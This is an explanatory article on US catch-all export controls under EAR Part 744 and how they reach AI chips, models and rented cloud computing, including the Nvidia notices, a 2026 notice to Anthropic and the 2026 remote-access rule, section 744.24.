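# Catch-all end-use and end-user controls in US export policy on AI

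## How an export can need a license when the item is on no list

Export controls are government rules on what may leave the country, who may receive it and for what purpose. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury Department enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or similar uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for these items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

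The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A US-made computer in Singapore remains "subject to the EAR", so BIS can require a license when its owner sends it to Malaysia (a "reexport") or hands it to another firm in Singapore (an "in-country transfer"). Some foreign-made goods are covered too. Most sales of items subject to the EAR need no license. When a license is required, it is because of what the item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

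A list-based control depends on the item. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which describes items in technical terms and gives each entry a classification number. If an exporter's product fits an entry, the entry and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a license. An end-user control depends on the recipient. The best-known is the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that exporters may not supply with specified items unless BIS agrees. An end-use control depends on the purpose, so the same computer may need a license for one laboratory's project and none for another's.

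In a 2023 essay for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein observed that the policy debate focused on item lists and the Entity List and overlooked end-use controls, which they thought already covered many dangerous uses of AI. They cited entry 4A004, which covers some unusual computers, including "neural computers", as an example of a list-based control. Their example of an end-user control was the Chinese AI chip firm Cambricon, which BIS put on the Entity List for allegedly trying to acquire US goods to support China's military modernization.

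A catch-all control is an end-use or end-user control that covers items on no list. An unlisted US-origin item is still subject to the end-use and end-user rules, though people generally associate export controls with classification numbers, as Cremean noted in *AI Export Controls* (2025).

A control list works well for items that have few uses outside a weapons program. But a missile program also needs pumps, machine tools and computers that any factory may buy, and requiring a license for all of them would burden a great deal of ordinary trade. According to CSET, the government introduced the catch-alls to deal with these widely available goods. The rules date from the early 1990s and came out of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which the George H. W. Bush administration announced in December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* still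 give "EPCI" as another name for the catch-all rule on missiles.

### The uses and users that the rules cover

Part 744 of the EAR holds the end-use and end-user controls. Six of its sections matter most here.

| Section | Use or user | Items | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives and certain other nuclear activities | Anything subject to the EAR | All countries outside an exempt group |
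| 744.3 | Rockets and drones | Anything subject to the EAR | Country Group D:4 (missile concerns); worldwide if for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Anything subject to the EAR | Worldwide |
| 744.21 | Military | Only items on a special list for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela; anything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus | The countries named |
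| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Anything subject to the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and Country Groups E:1 and E:2 |
| 744.6 | "Support" by U.S. persons for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | No US item necessary | Depends on the use |

The nuclear rule is narrower than its title suggests. It appears as *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. As of August 2026, the rule covered direct and indirect use in nuclear explosives, in reactors and fuel plants without international safeguards, and in sensitive steps such as enrichment and reprocessing even where safeguards apply. It did not cover ordinary power reactors under international safeguards.

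The missile rule, eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers more than missiles. Its "rocket systems" include space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, and its drones include target and reconnaissance drones. A civilian satellite launcher in a D:4 country is therefore covered if it has a range of at least 300 kilometers. If a rocket or drone will be used to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the rule applies at any range and in any country, except to the nuclear delivery programs of NATO's own nuclear powers. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* also has no geographic limit.

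For China, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, in the text of December 2024, applies only to the items in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, so this military rule is not strictly a catch-all. The supplement is quite specific, with one entry covering depleted uranium shielding in shipments of more than 1,000 kilograms. The definition of a military end user is much broader, and includes the armed services, the national police and any company whose functions are intended to support the making or upkeep of military equipment. A company can meet this definition without being on BIS's list of military end users, so exporters have to work out for themselves whether an unlisted company qualifies.

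The military-intelligence rule covers every item subject to the EAR, but it applies to far fewer users. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers* covers the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the armed forces. Its non-exhaustive list names one for China, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. License applications face a presumption of denial. Both rules have stayed in place through later changes to the country groups. In February 2026, BIS removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, but kept it under 744.21 and 744.22.

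### U.S. persons and "support"

Section 744.6 restricts the conduct of "U.S. persons", even when no item involved is subject to the EAR. A "U.S. person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or other protected individual, a company organized under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone physically in the United States. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires such a person to have a license to "support" work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or plants for certain chemical-weapon precursors, or to "support" the military-intelligence bodies of the countries in 744.22. BIS added the military-intelligence restriction in *Expansion of certain end use and end user controls* (2021).

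"Support" includes shipping a foreign item from one foreign country to another for one of these uses, transferring it within a country, and facilitating either. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the use, which accounts for most of the definition's breadth. The examples include financing, storage, freight forwarding and negotiation. A US engineer who tunes foreign software for a foreign bioweapons program needs a license even if the project involves no US product, and BIS will deny the application if the help would make a material contribution.

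The section still has gaps. Its general prohibitions do not cover ordinary military uses, and its missile clause depends on BIS's definition of "missiles", which requires a payload of at least 500 kilograms as well as a range of 300 kilometers. Section 744.3 has no payload threshold. As a result, exporting a US-made part for a light, long-range reconnaissance drone can require a license, while an American who advises on the same drone abroad may not need one if they use nothing subject to the EAR.

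### What the exporter has to know

All of these prohibitions ordinarily depend on the exporter's "knowledge". The EAR definition, as quoted by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. The "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing it with a "reasonable person" standard, which would have shifted attention from what the exporter was aware of to what a sensible exporter would have realized. CSET was still describing the "high probability" test in 2023.

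In practice, exporters apply the knowledge standard by looking for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 examples. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers and a customer declining routine installation and training, while others concern chip factories and their owners. Exporters who see no red flag may generally rely on what the customer says and have no duty to investigate. If they do see one, they have to inquire and then reassess all the information in light of the answers. The sale can go ahead if the answers resolve the concern. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application.

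According to its disclaimer, the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. It matters because of the definition of knowledge, under which a seller who ships despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it "knew". A company also cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a sales force told to keep customers from discussing the end use. It usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

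BIS can also require a license regardless of what the person knows. Under the weapons and military rules, it may issue an "is informed" notice telling a person that a transaction needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use or of diversion to one. The threshold for the activities of U.S. persons is lower on its face, since an activity need only be one that "could involve" support. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice, which may be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. Once BIS has informed the exporter, a shipment already in transit may go no further without a license. The absence of a notice does not excuse anyone who had knowledge.

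BIS can also notify everyone at once by regulation. In October 2022, it informed all U.S. persons that they needed a license for certain work supporting advanced chip production in China.

### A server for an aerospace firm

Suppose a US company has an order for a server that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List. The buyer, an aerospace firm in a D:4 country that is not under embargo, is not on any list either.

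The firm says it will keep maintenance records for airliners on the server, and nothing about the order looks odd. The seller may rely on this and ship without a license. If the firm later moves the server to a rocket design office, the seller has not broken section 744.3, because that section depends on what the exporter knew at the time of export. The firm may well have broken it, because in-country transfers include changes of end use as well as changes of user. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states this explicitly.

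Suppose instead that the firm wants far more computing power than maintenance records could need, turns down the installation included in the price, and is vague when the salesman asks why. The server is still unlisted and the seller still has no proof of anything, but it has to inquire before it ships. If the firm can show that it also runs airflow simulations for passenger jets and has its own technicians, the sale can proceed without a license. If the firm stays evasive, the seller should decline the sale or apply for a license.

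In a third version, one of the seller's engineers hears from the firm's staff that the server is for simulating the flight of a rocket with a range of 400 kilometers. The seller now has knowledge and needs a license, even if the rocket is meant for launching satellites, and no license exception is available. If the engineer had learned only that the work concerned "a rocket", and the seller could not establish its range, the sale would still need a license, because 744.3 expressly covers that uncertainty. BIS would review the application case by case and deny it if the server would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. A separate provision of BIS's regulations forbids anyone to finance, store, forward or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so a bank or freight agent that knew the facts would risk violating it by helping with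 an unlicensed sale.

Finally, suppose the seller has noticed nothing suspicious, but BIS has intelligence about the firm and sends the seller a notice covering servers for it. The seller needs a license from that moment, however innocent the order looks. A competitor that has received no notice could still sell the firm an identical server without a license, provided it has no knowledge of missile work.

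### The letters to Nvidia

BIS has used the notice power on AI chips. On August 26, 2022, the government informed Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 processors to China and Russia. According to Nvidia's August 31 securities filing, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a military end use or military end user. The list that limits section 744.21 for China did not restrict the notice, because that section's notice clause covers "any item". Nvidia told investors that the requirement might affect about $400 million of potential sales to China that quarter, out of expected revenue of about $5.9 billion. Six weeks after the notice, BIS replaced the letter with a list-based control by adding performance thresholds for advanced chips to the Commerce Control List.

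Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed under the thresholds, including the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government informed the company that the H20 also needed a license for export to China and the other D:5 countries. According to Nvidia's April 15 filing, the stated reason this time was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. Another end-use rule, section 744.23, covers supercomputers. Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter and said it had been unable to ship H20s that would have brought in another $2.5 billion in revenue.

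## The 2023 argument that existing rules already reach dangerous uses of AI

Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama and later practiced at the law firm Akin Gump while holding a position at CSET. Weinstein was a research fellow at CSET, which published their essay as a blog post in mid-2023. AI researchers and executives had recently signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and there were many calls for new regulation. Wolf and Weinstein were more concerned that hostile states might soon use AI on the battlefield or to develop weapons of mass destruction.

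The CSET essay says only that "in many cases" the government "may already have" the authority it needs to deal with AI in traditional areas of national security. It argues that checking existing law first would save time and avoid overregulation that could hurt American companies. It does not propose replacing the control list or the Entity List. The essay is mainly about AI models and their uses, and the argument's extension to chips and cloud computing came largely from other work.

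The argument has five premises:

- The catch-all rules cover any US-origin model, software or technology if the exporter has knowledge of a weapons use.
- The U.S.-person controls cover help for a weapons program even if the model is foreign or open source.
- These controls restrict what people do and leave them free to publish, so they avoid the First Amendment problem of prior restraint.
- BIS can extend the controls to new activities by finding that they "could involve" a listed use.
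- Such rules can help where officials cannot define a technical threshold for dangerous AI.

### When the item is an AI model

Wolf and Weinstein give the example of a foreign company that plans to send a US-origin model to another company overseas. If BIS saw a risk that someone would use the model to develop a missile, it could inform the sender that it needed a license, and would probably refuse one. This seems right for a transfer of the model itself, because the weapons rules apply to everything subject to the EAR, and unpublished model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) probably count as technology or software.

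Most users, however, send prompts to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that view, selling a missile laboratory access to a model may not be an export. A US developer that knew about the missile work would still be performing a service for that work, so the US-person controls could apply. They would apply to a foreign reseller only if it was acting for a US person.

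A model's answers may also be exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading US developers. Each model answered straightforward questions with information that the State Department's weapons rules would probably control, in at least one category of weapons. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. The article argues that the developer is usually the exporter of such an answer, and that an answer to one user is not "published" just because the model is open to the public. This is mostly a matter for list-based controls, because the information relates to listed weapons. The catch-alls would apply to an unlisted answer only if the company knew of a weapons use, and a company with millions of anonymous users will seldom know that.

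In June 2026 the government used the notice power on a commercial AI model for the first time. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 models. According to press reports, another company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

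The letter cited the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22, and a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using that rule to require a license for every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because a user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). But under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees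 in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

The episode supports Wolf and Weinstein on how quickly BIS can act. The letter needed no new regulation and had no interagency review, which BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress was unnecessary (S&P Global, 2026). The episode is weaker evidence for their legal argument, which concerned a particular transfer with a risk of weapons use, because the letter covered ordinary customers worldwide. Some members of Congress have also wanted clearer authority. The American Action Forum, a policy research group, describes a bipartisan bill that would let BIS control exports of covered AI systems, though the bill does not prove that BIS lacks that power now.

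### Foreign and open models

The catch-all rules on items mostly do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software or technology is not subject to the EAR if it is publicly available without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on a public website is enough. BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a firearm, but not for model weights. A model whose license forbids redistribution might not qualify as published.

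In their CSET essay, Wolf and Weinstein describe the catch-alls as covering "any type" of US-origin software and don't mention this exclusion. They rely on the US-person controls to fill the gap. They argue that because these controls apply to activities, it does not matter whether the software is foreign, open source or the result of fundamental research.

In July 2024, BIS proposed to exclude from "support" any activities related to published items or the results of fundamental research. It said in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) that this would make a "longstanding policy" explicit. If so, BIS was already reading the rule more narrowly than Wolf and Weinstein when they wrote. But the wording of the regulation favors their reading. As of August 2026, the eCFR text expressly excluded published information and software from the section's chipmaking controls, but not from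 its weapons prohibitions. BIS could still find it awkward to bring a case that contradicted its own account of the policy.

A US engineer who adapts an open model for a foreign bioweapons program could argue that all of the work relates to a published item. BIS could answer that the fine-tuning, the program's private data and the engineer's advice are not published, and BIS seems to have the better argument. The engineer would be in serious legal trouble anyway, because a separate criminal statute forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or organization develop a biological weapon. If the model were foreign and unpublished, the engineer could not use the published-items argument.

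A developer who posts weights online without knowing of any misuse breaks neither set of rules, even if a weapons program later downloads them. If the program then asks for help using the model and the developer knowingly agrees, the developer needs a license for that help.

BIS might try to stop the release beforehand, since the weights are not yet published at that point. This would raise the problem of prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance, which US courts rarely allow. Wolf and Weinstein answer that the U.S.-person controls restrict activities, not the information or software that people release. That is convincing for someone who runs a weapons laboratory's servers, but less so for someone who advises it, because advice is both a service and speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training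 and expert advice, but rejected the government's argument that the ban regulated only conduct. A ban on knowingly advising a weapons program would probably survive too. An order against publishing model weights would be much harder to defend, and the distinction between conduct and publication would count against it.

Wolf and Weinstein concede that US rules do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction. These controls therefore do not apply to a foreign team that uses a foreign model without help from a US person. The team's computers may still be subject to the EAR, in which case a supplier who knew about a bioweapons project would need a license to sell them to the team.

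They also concede that export controls do not cover misuse that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreign person. If an American uses a chatbot to plan a nerve-gas attack on an American city, the case falls under criminal law. The EAR could apply if a foreign person took part, because releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

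They concede that the controls do not apply to someone who develops AI without knowing that it could support a weapons program and has received no notice from BIS. This remaining gap is probably the largest in practice, because a developer cannot withhold a model from a weapons program it does not know about.

### Extending a weapons rule to chip factories

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking, which Allen (2025) describes as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy. They included the notice to all U.S. persons about advanced chip production in China, which relied on BIS's power over activities that "could involve" support for a listed weapons use. The notice applied even to foreign equipment outside the EAR, so an American engineer could need a license to service a Dutch machine in a Chinese chip factory.

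BIS has since extended the rule to Macau and all D:5 countries. The eCFR text of August 2026 covers shipping, servicing and facilitating the supply of any item for factories that make advanced chips. It also covers certain chipmaking items when the supplier does not know how advanced the factory's chips are, and some sophisticated tools "regardless of end use or end user". BIS excludes clerical work and published information. It also exempts individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, so the engineer may no longer need a license if the employer is Dutch.

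The justification is indirect. Advanced chips go into supercomputers and AI systems, which a government could use to design weapons, but BIS does not have to show that a particular factory's chips will be used this way. A factory may make only phone processors, yet an American who services its machines can need a license under the same section as one who works for a nerve-gas plant. The obvious objection is that BIS is using a weapons rule to regulate an industry. Electric power and engineering education can also help a weapons program, and the phrase "could involve" sets no clear limit on what BIS can control. Procedural checks are also few, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment.

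BIS can answer that computing matters to weapons design, and that officials will rarely be able to trace a chip from a Chinese factory to a weapons laboratory. Wolf and Weinstein are right that the legal structure can be extended, since BIS extended it in 2022 and both the Biden and Trump administrations kept the extension. They observed that BIS had put chipmaking on the same legal footing as weapons of mass destruction. They called whether it should have done so a "critical topic of debate" but chose not to address it.

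By similar reasoning, BIS could inform U.S. persons that training powerful models for Chinese customers could involve support for weapons. BIS partly did so in May 2025, when it determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses. The resulting license requirements still depended on knowledge that someone would use the model for such a purpose, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*.

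### Controls without a technical threshold

Wolf and Weinstein suggested that controls on people's activities could be useful if officials could not write "clear and enforceable technical thresholds" for AI systems. BIS tried to set such a threshold in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list based on the amount of computation used to train them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, but BIS issued its statement on AI training at the same time, so it still had a policy to rely on without the threshold. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* called this new catch-all policy "potentially broader" than the restrictions on weights.

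Under an end-use rule, someone still has to decide which cases are dangerous. Either exporters judge what their customers are doing, or officials choose who will receive a notice. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards officials could use. They could restrict a model only if it materially added to what an adversary could already do with other models, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic argued that other available models could do what had alarmed the government, which would matter under the first standard but not the second. The government had not published a standard linking tests of a model's abilities to particular restrictions, so other developers could only guess what would lead officials to send them a notice.

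Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a temporary list entry once it had identified the technical parameters of concern. Such an entry would probably be clearer than a series of letters for a model that has dangerous hacking abilities and a great many ordinary users. End-use rules work better when the purpose is easier to recognize than the dangerous technology, as when a known missile program asks for help with a model that has no special capabilities.

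### Support for foreign armies, police and spies

Wolf and Weinstein also pointed to a power BIS had not yet used. In December 2022 Congress allowed BIS to control US persons' activities relating to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". Apart from weapons of mass destruction and related activities, the statute had previously mentioned only military intelligence. The new wording could cover an American who adapts a surveillance model for a civilian spy agency. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations already require authorization for Americans who help foreigners develop, produce or use items on the US Munitions List, but armies and police forces also use many commercial products not on that list.

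BIS proposed two rules under this power in July 2024. One would have required U.S. persons to get a license to support armed forces or military production in Macau and the D:5 countries, or the intelligence agencies of 45 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS said a license could be needed to help an electronics company develop chips that the armed services of a D:5 country had ordered, or to provide ordinary information technology services to an intelligence agency. The same proposal would have made the military rule for China a catch-all control by extending it from the items in its special supplement to everything subject to the EAR.

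In a companion proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) dealt with U.S. persons' support for foreign security services and proposed adding facial recognition technology to the control list.

The proposals were less useful for open models than Wolf and Weinstein had hoped, because the exclusion for published items would have applied to the new military and intelligence controls as well as the older weapons controls. The two had valued the new power partly because it could apply even to open-source AI software.

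BIS had adopted neither set of U.S.-person controls by August 2026. Section 744.6 still covered military intelligence at that point, but not ordinary armed forces, police or civilian intelligence. The military and intelligence rule has stayed on the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* reported that its target date had moved from July 2024 to August 2025. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* listed it among rules at the final stage. A 2026 agenda again described it as a proposed rule, expected within the next year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The firm's summary does not mention the companion rule on security services.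 Under the August 2026 text, an American would need a license under section 744.6 to adapt an unpublished foreign surveillance model for China's military intelligence service, but not to do the same work for the Chinese police.

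## From weapons uses to rented computing power

The 2022 chip controls restricted which chips a Chinese company could buy, but a company can also train a model on chips that it rents in someone else's data center and uses over the internet. This remote access is often sold as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents computing capacity and runs its own software on it.

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR mainly govern the movement of items, and a customer who sends in data and gets back results never receives the chip. A US cloud company that knew its customer was designing missiles could still need a license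 under the US-person controls. But an ordinary Chinese AI company could lawfully rent the use of chips it was not allowed to buy.

This has become a large exception. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China may have remote access to computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If so, renting would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent, according to the paper.

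### The 2023 debate over cloud access

In 2023, Weinstein also studied rented chips with Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Timothy Fist, in work for CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that was separate from the essay with Wolf. They advised against a general control on Chinese access to cloud computing and examined a narrower one on access by military, security and intelligence services. A few months earlier, Congress had given BIS power over U.S. persons' support for such services, so a narrow control on US cloud companies had a plausible legal basis.

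A practical reason for keeping the control narrow was that a Chinese firm that lost access to an American cloud could move to a Chinese one, and the American provider would lose both the revenue and any knowledge of what the customer was doing. But a narrow control, like every end-user rule, can be evaded, since a military laboratory can rent computing power through a company with an innocent-sounding name.

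Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, also writing in 2023, saw cloud access as a more precise point of control than chip exports. A government has little control over a chip once it has been exported, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing each customer gets and cut a customer off at any time. This precision is mostly about quantity, however, because a provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long but may know very little about what the customer's model is for.

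### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS described its policy statement of May 13, 2025 as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It did not declare cloud computing to be an export. It described three situations in which the existing catch-all controls might require a license:

- A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
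- A provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training, which counts as an in-country transfer.
- A U.S. person supports the training, or performs any contract, service or employment knowing that it may assist it.

The sentence that introduces the list creates a difficulty by limiting the license requirement to cases where there is knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The three descriptions then refer to knowledge of a much more common fact, that the customer has its headquarters in China or another D:5 country.

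Suppose a data center in Malaysia trains a translation model for a publisher in Shanghai. The second description fits this case, but nobody involved knows of any weapons or intelligence use. The statement's literal wording requires both kinds of knowledge, so the data center needs no license. A&O Shearman also reads it this way, and this is probably the better reading because the catch-all rules that BIS cited all depend on a prohibited use or user.

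On that reading, the statement added little to the law, since anyone who knew that chips would serve a military-intelligence agency already needed a license. It mattered more as a warning. BIS published red flags with it, and a cautious provider could worry that BIS would later treat a large training run for a Chinese customer as evidence of a "high probability" of military use. BIS also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

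The statement covered only training. A provider that ran a finished model for a Chinese company was outside all three descriptions.

BIS next dealt with remote access through conditions on chip sales. A January 2026 rule on exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient of the chips to screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. This requirement did not address data centers in third countries that were renting chips to Chinese companies.

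### How section 744.24 works

BIS dropped the weapons test for large-scale rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule uses "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as an executive order requires, but it concerns the same kinds of chips and models as before. Unusually for an EAR rule, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

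The new section, 744.24, applies only to listed items. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies them as entries 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced chips and computers containing them, along with related entries such as 5A992.z for servers, and the associated software and technology. The section excludes high-bandwidth memory, which is also in 3A090. The data center can be in any foreign country. Building a covered US chip into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of US content.

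An exporter needs a license if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to a covered customer. The usual EAR definition of knowledge applies. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. They do not have to know anything about the customer's model.

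A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Indirect access also counts, so a Chinese company that rents through a Japanese reseller is still covered.

Computing power is "significant" when its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's power, roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The operator has to add up the TPP of the chips in a single data center, and across "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold, among other provisions, before the January 19, 2027 deadline.

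The control still applies after the first sale. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license, even if they took no part in the original export.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Japan to rank videos without triggering section 744.24. If it used the same chips to train a chatbot, the data center would need a license. The exemption may be hard to police, because a provider that rents out bare machines does not normally check what runs on them.

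Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered customers when the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a license. The rule requires operators to have the license by that date, so an application still pending at BIS may not be enough. Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years.

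BIS will review applications case by case. This is more favorable to applicants than the presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 give about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without the shortcut known as sparsity, which can double the advertised figure. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The number of H100s at the threshold is then

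12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

Nvidia usually sells these chips in servers of eight, so this is 95 servers. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. A data center would reach the threshold with about 333 of them, or 42 servers.

TPP measures the capacity a customer can use, but not how long the customer uses it. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it, although the second can do over 100 times as much computing. Two sites with 500 H100s each are also under the threshold if the operator really keeps them separate. Splitting a customer's work between sites makes it harder to train one large model, but is less of a problem for running many copies of a finished one.

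### A customer in Singapore

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data center in Osaka with 2,000 H100s. It bought them in 2025 for Japanese customers, and the seller had no reason to expect customers from elsewhere. In December 2026 a software company in Singapore, a subsidiary of a firm in Shenzhen, asks to rent 1,000 of the chips to train a model for reading medical scans.

If the subsidiary tried to buy the chips, the seller would need a license. Since November 2023, BIS has required one for sales of advanced chips to companies whose parents are in D:5 countries, even when the companies themselves are elsewhere. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 31, 2026, after some companies had wondered whether the requirement had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. But under BIS's older view of cloud computing, the subsidiary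 could have rented the chips instead.

The Osaka company needs a license under section 744.24 because the 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, the customer's ultimate parent is in China, and the new rental is a change of use. The medical purpose does not affect whether a license is required, although BIS could consider it when reviewing the application. The 2025 seller has done nothing wrong.

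If the subsidiary asked for 500 chips instead, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, section 744.24 would not apply, provided the Osaka company was not also supplying other Chinese customers. (The threshold is an aggregate, so it is safer to count all Chinese customers together.) The older catch-alls would still apply, so the company would need a license for even one chip if it knew that the Shenzhen firm was training a model for Chinese military intelligence.

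If the Singapore company were independent and had a Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake, it would have no Chinese parent, and the rental would not need a license under this section. The Osaka company would still have to look into the ownership before relying on that conclusion.

### From the purpose to the customer

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a fair description relative to the 2023 restriction on selling chips to Chinese-owned companies, but the new control differs in kind from the weapons rules. Section 744.24 is formally an end-use control because it depends on how a data center will use the chips, but it covers only listed items, so it is not strictly a catch-all. The license requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. The purpose of the computing matters only for the recommender exemption and when BIS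 reviews an application.

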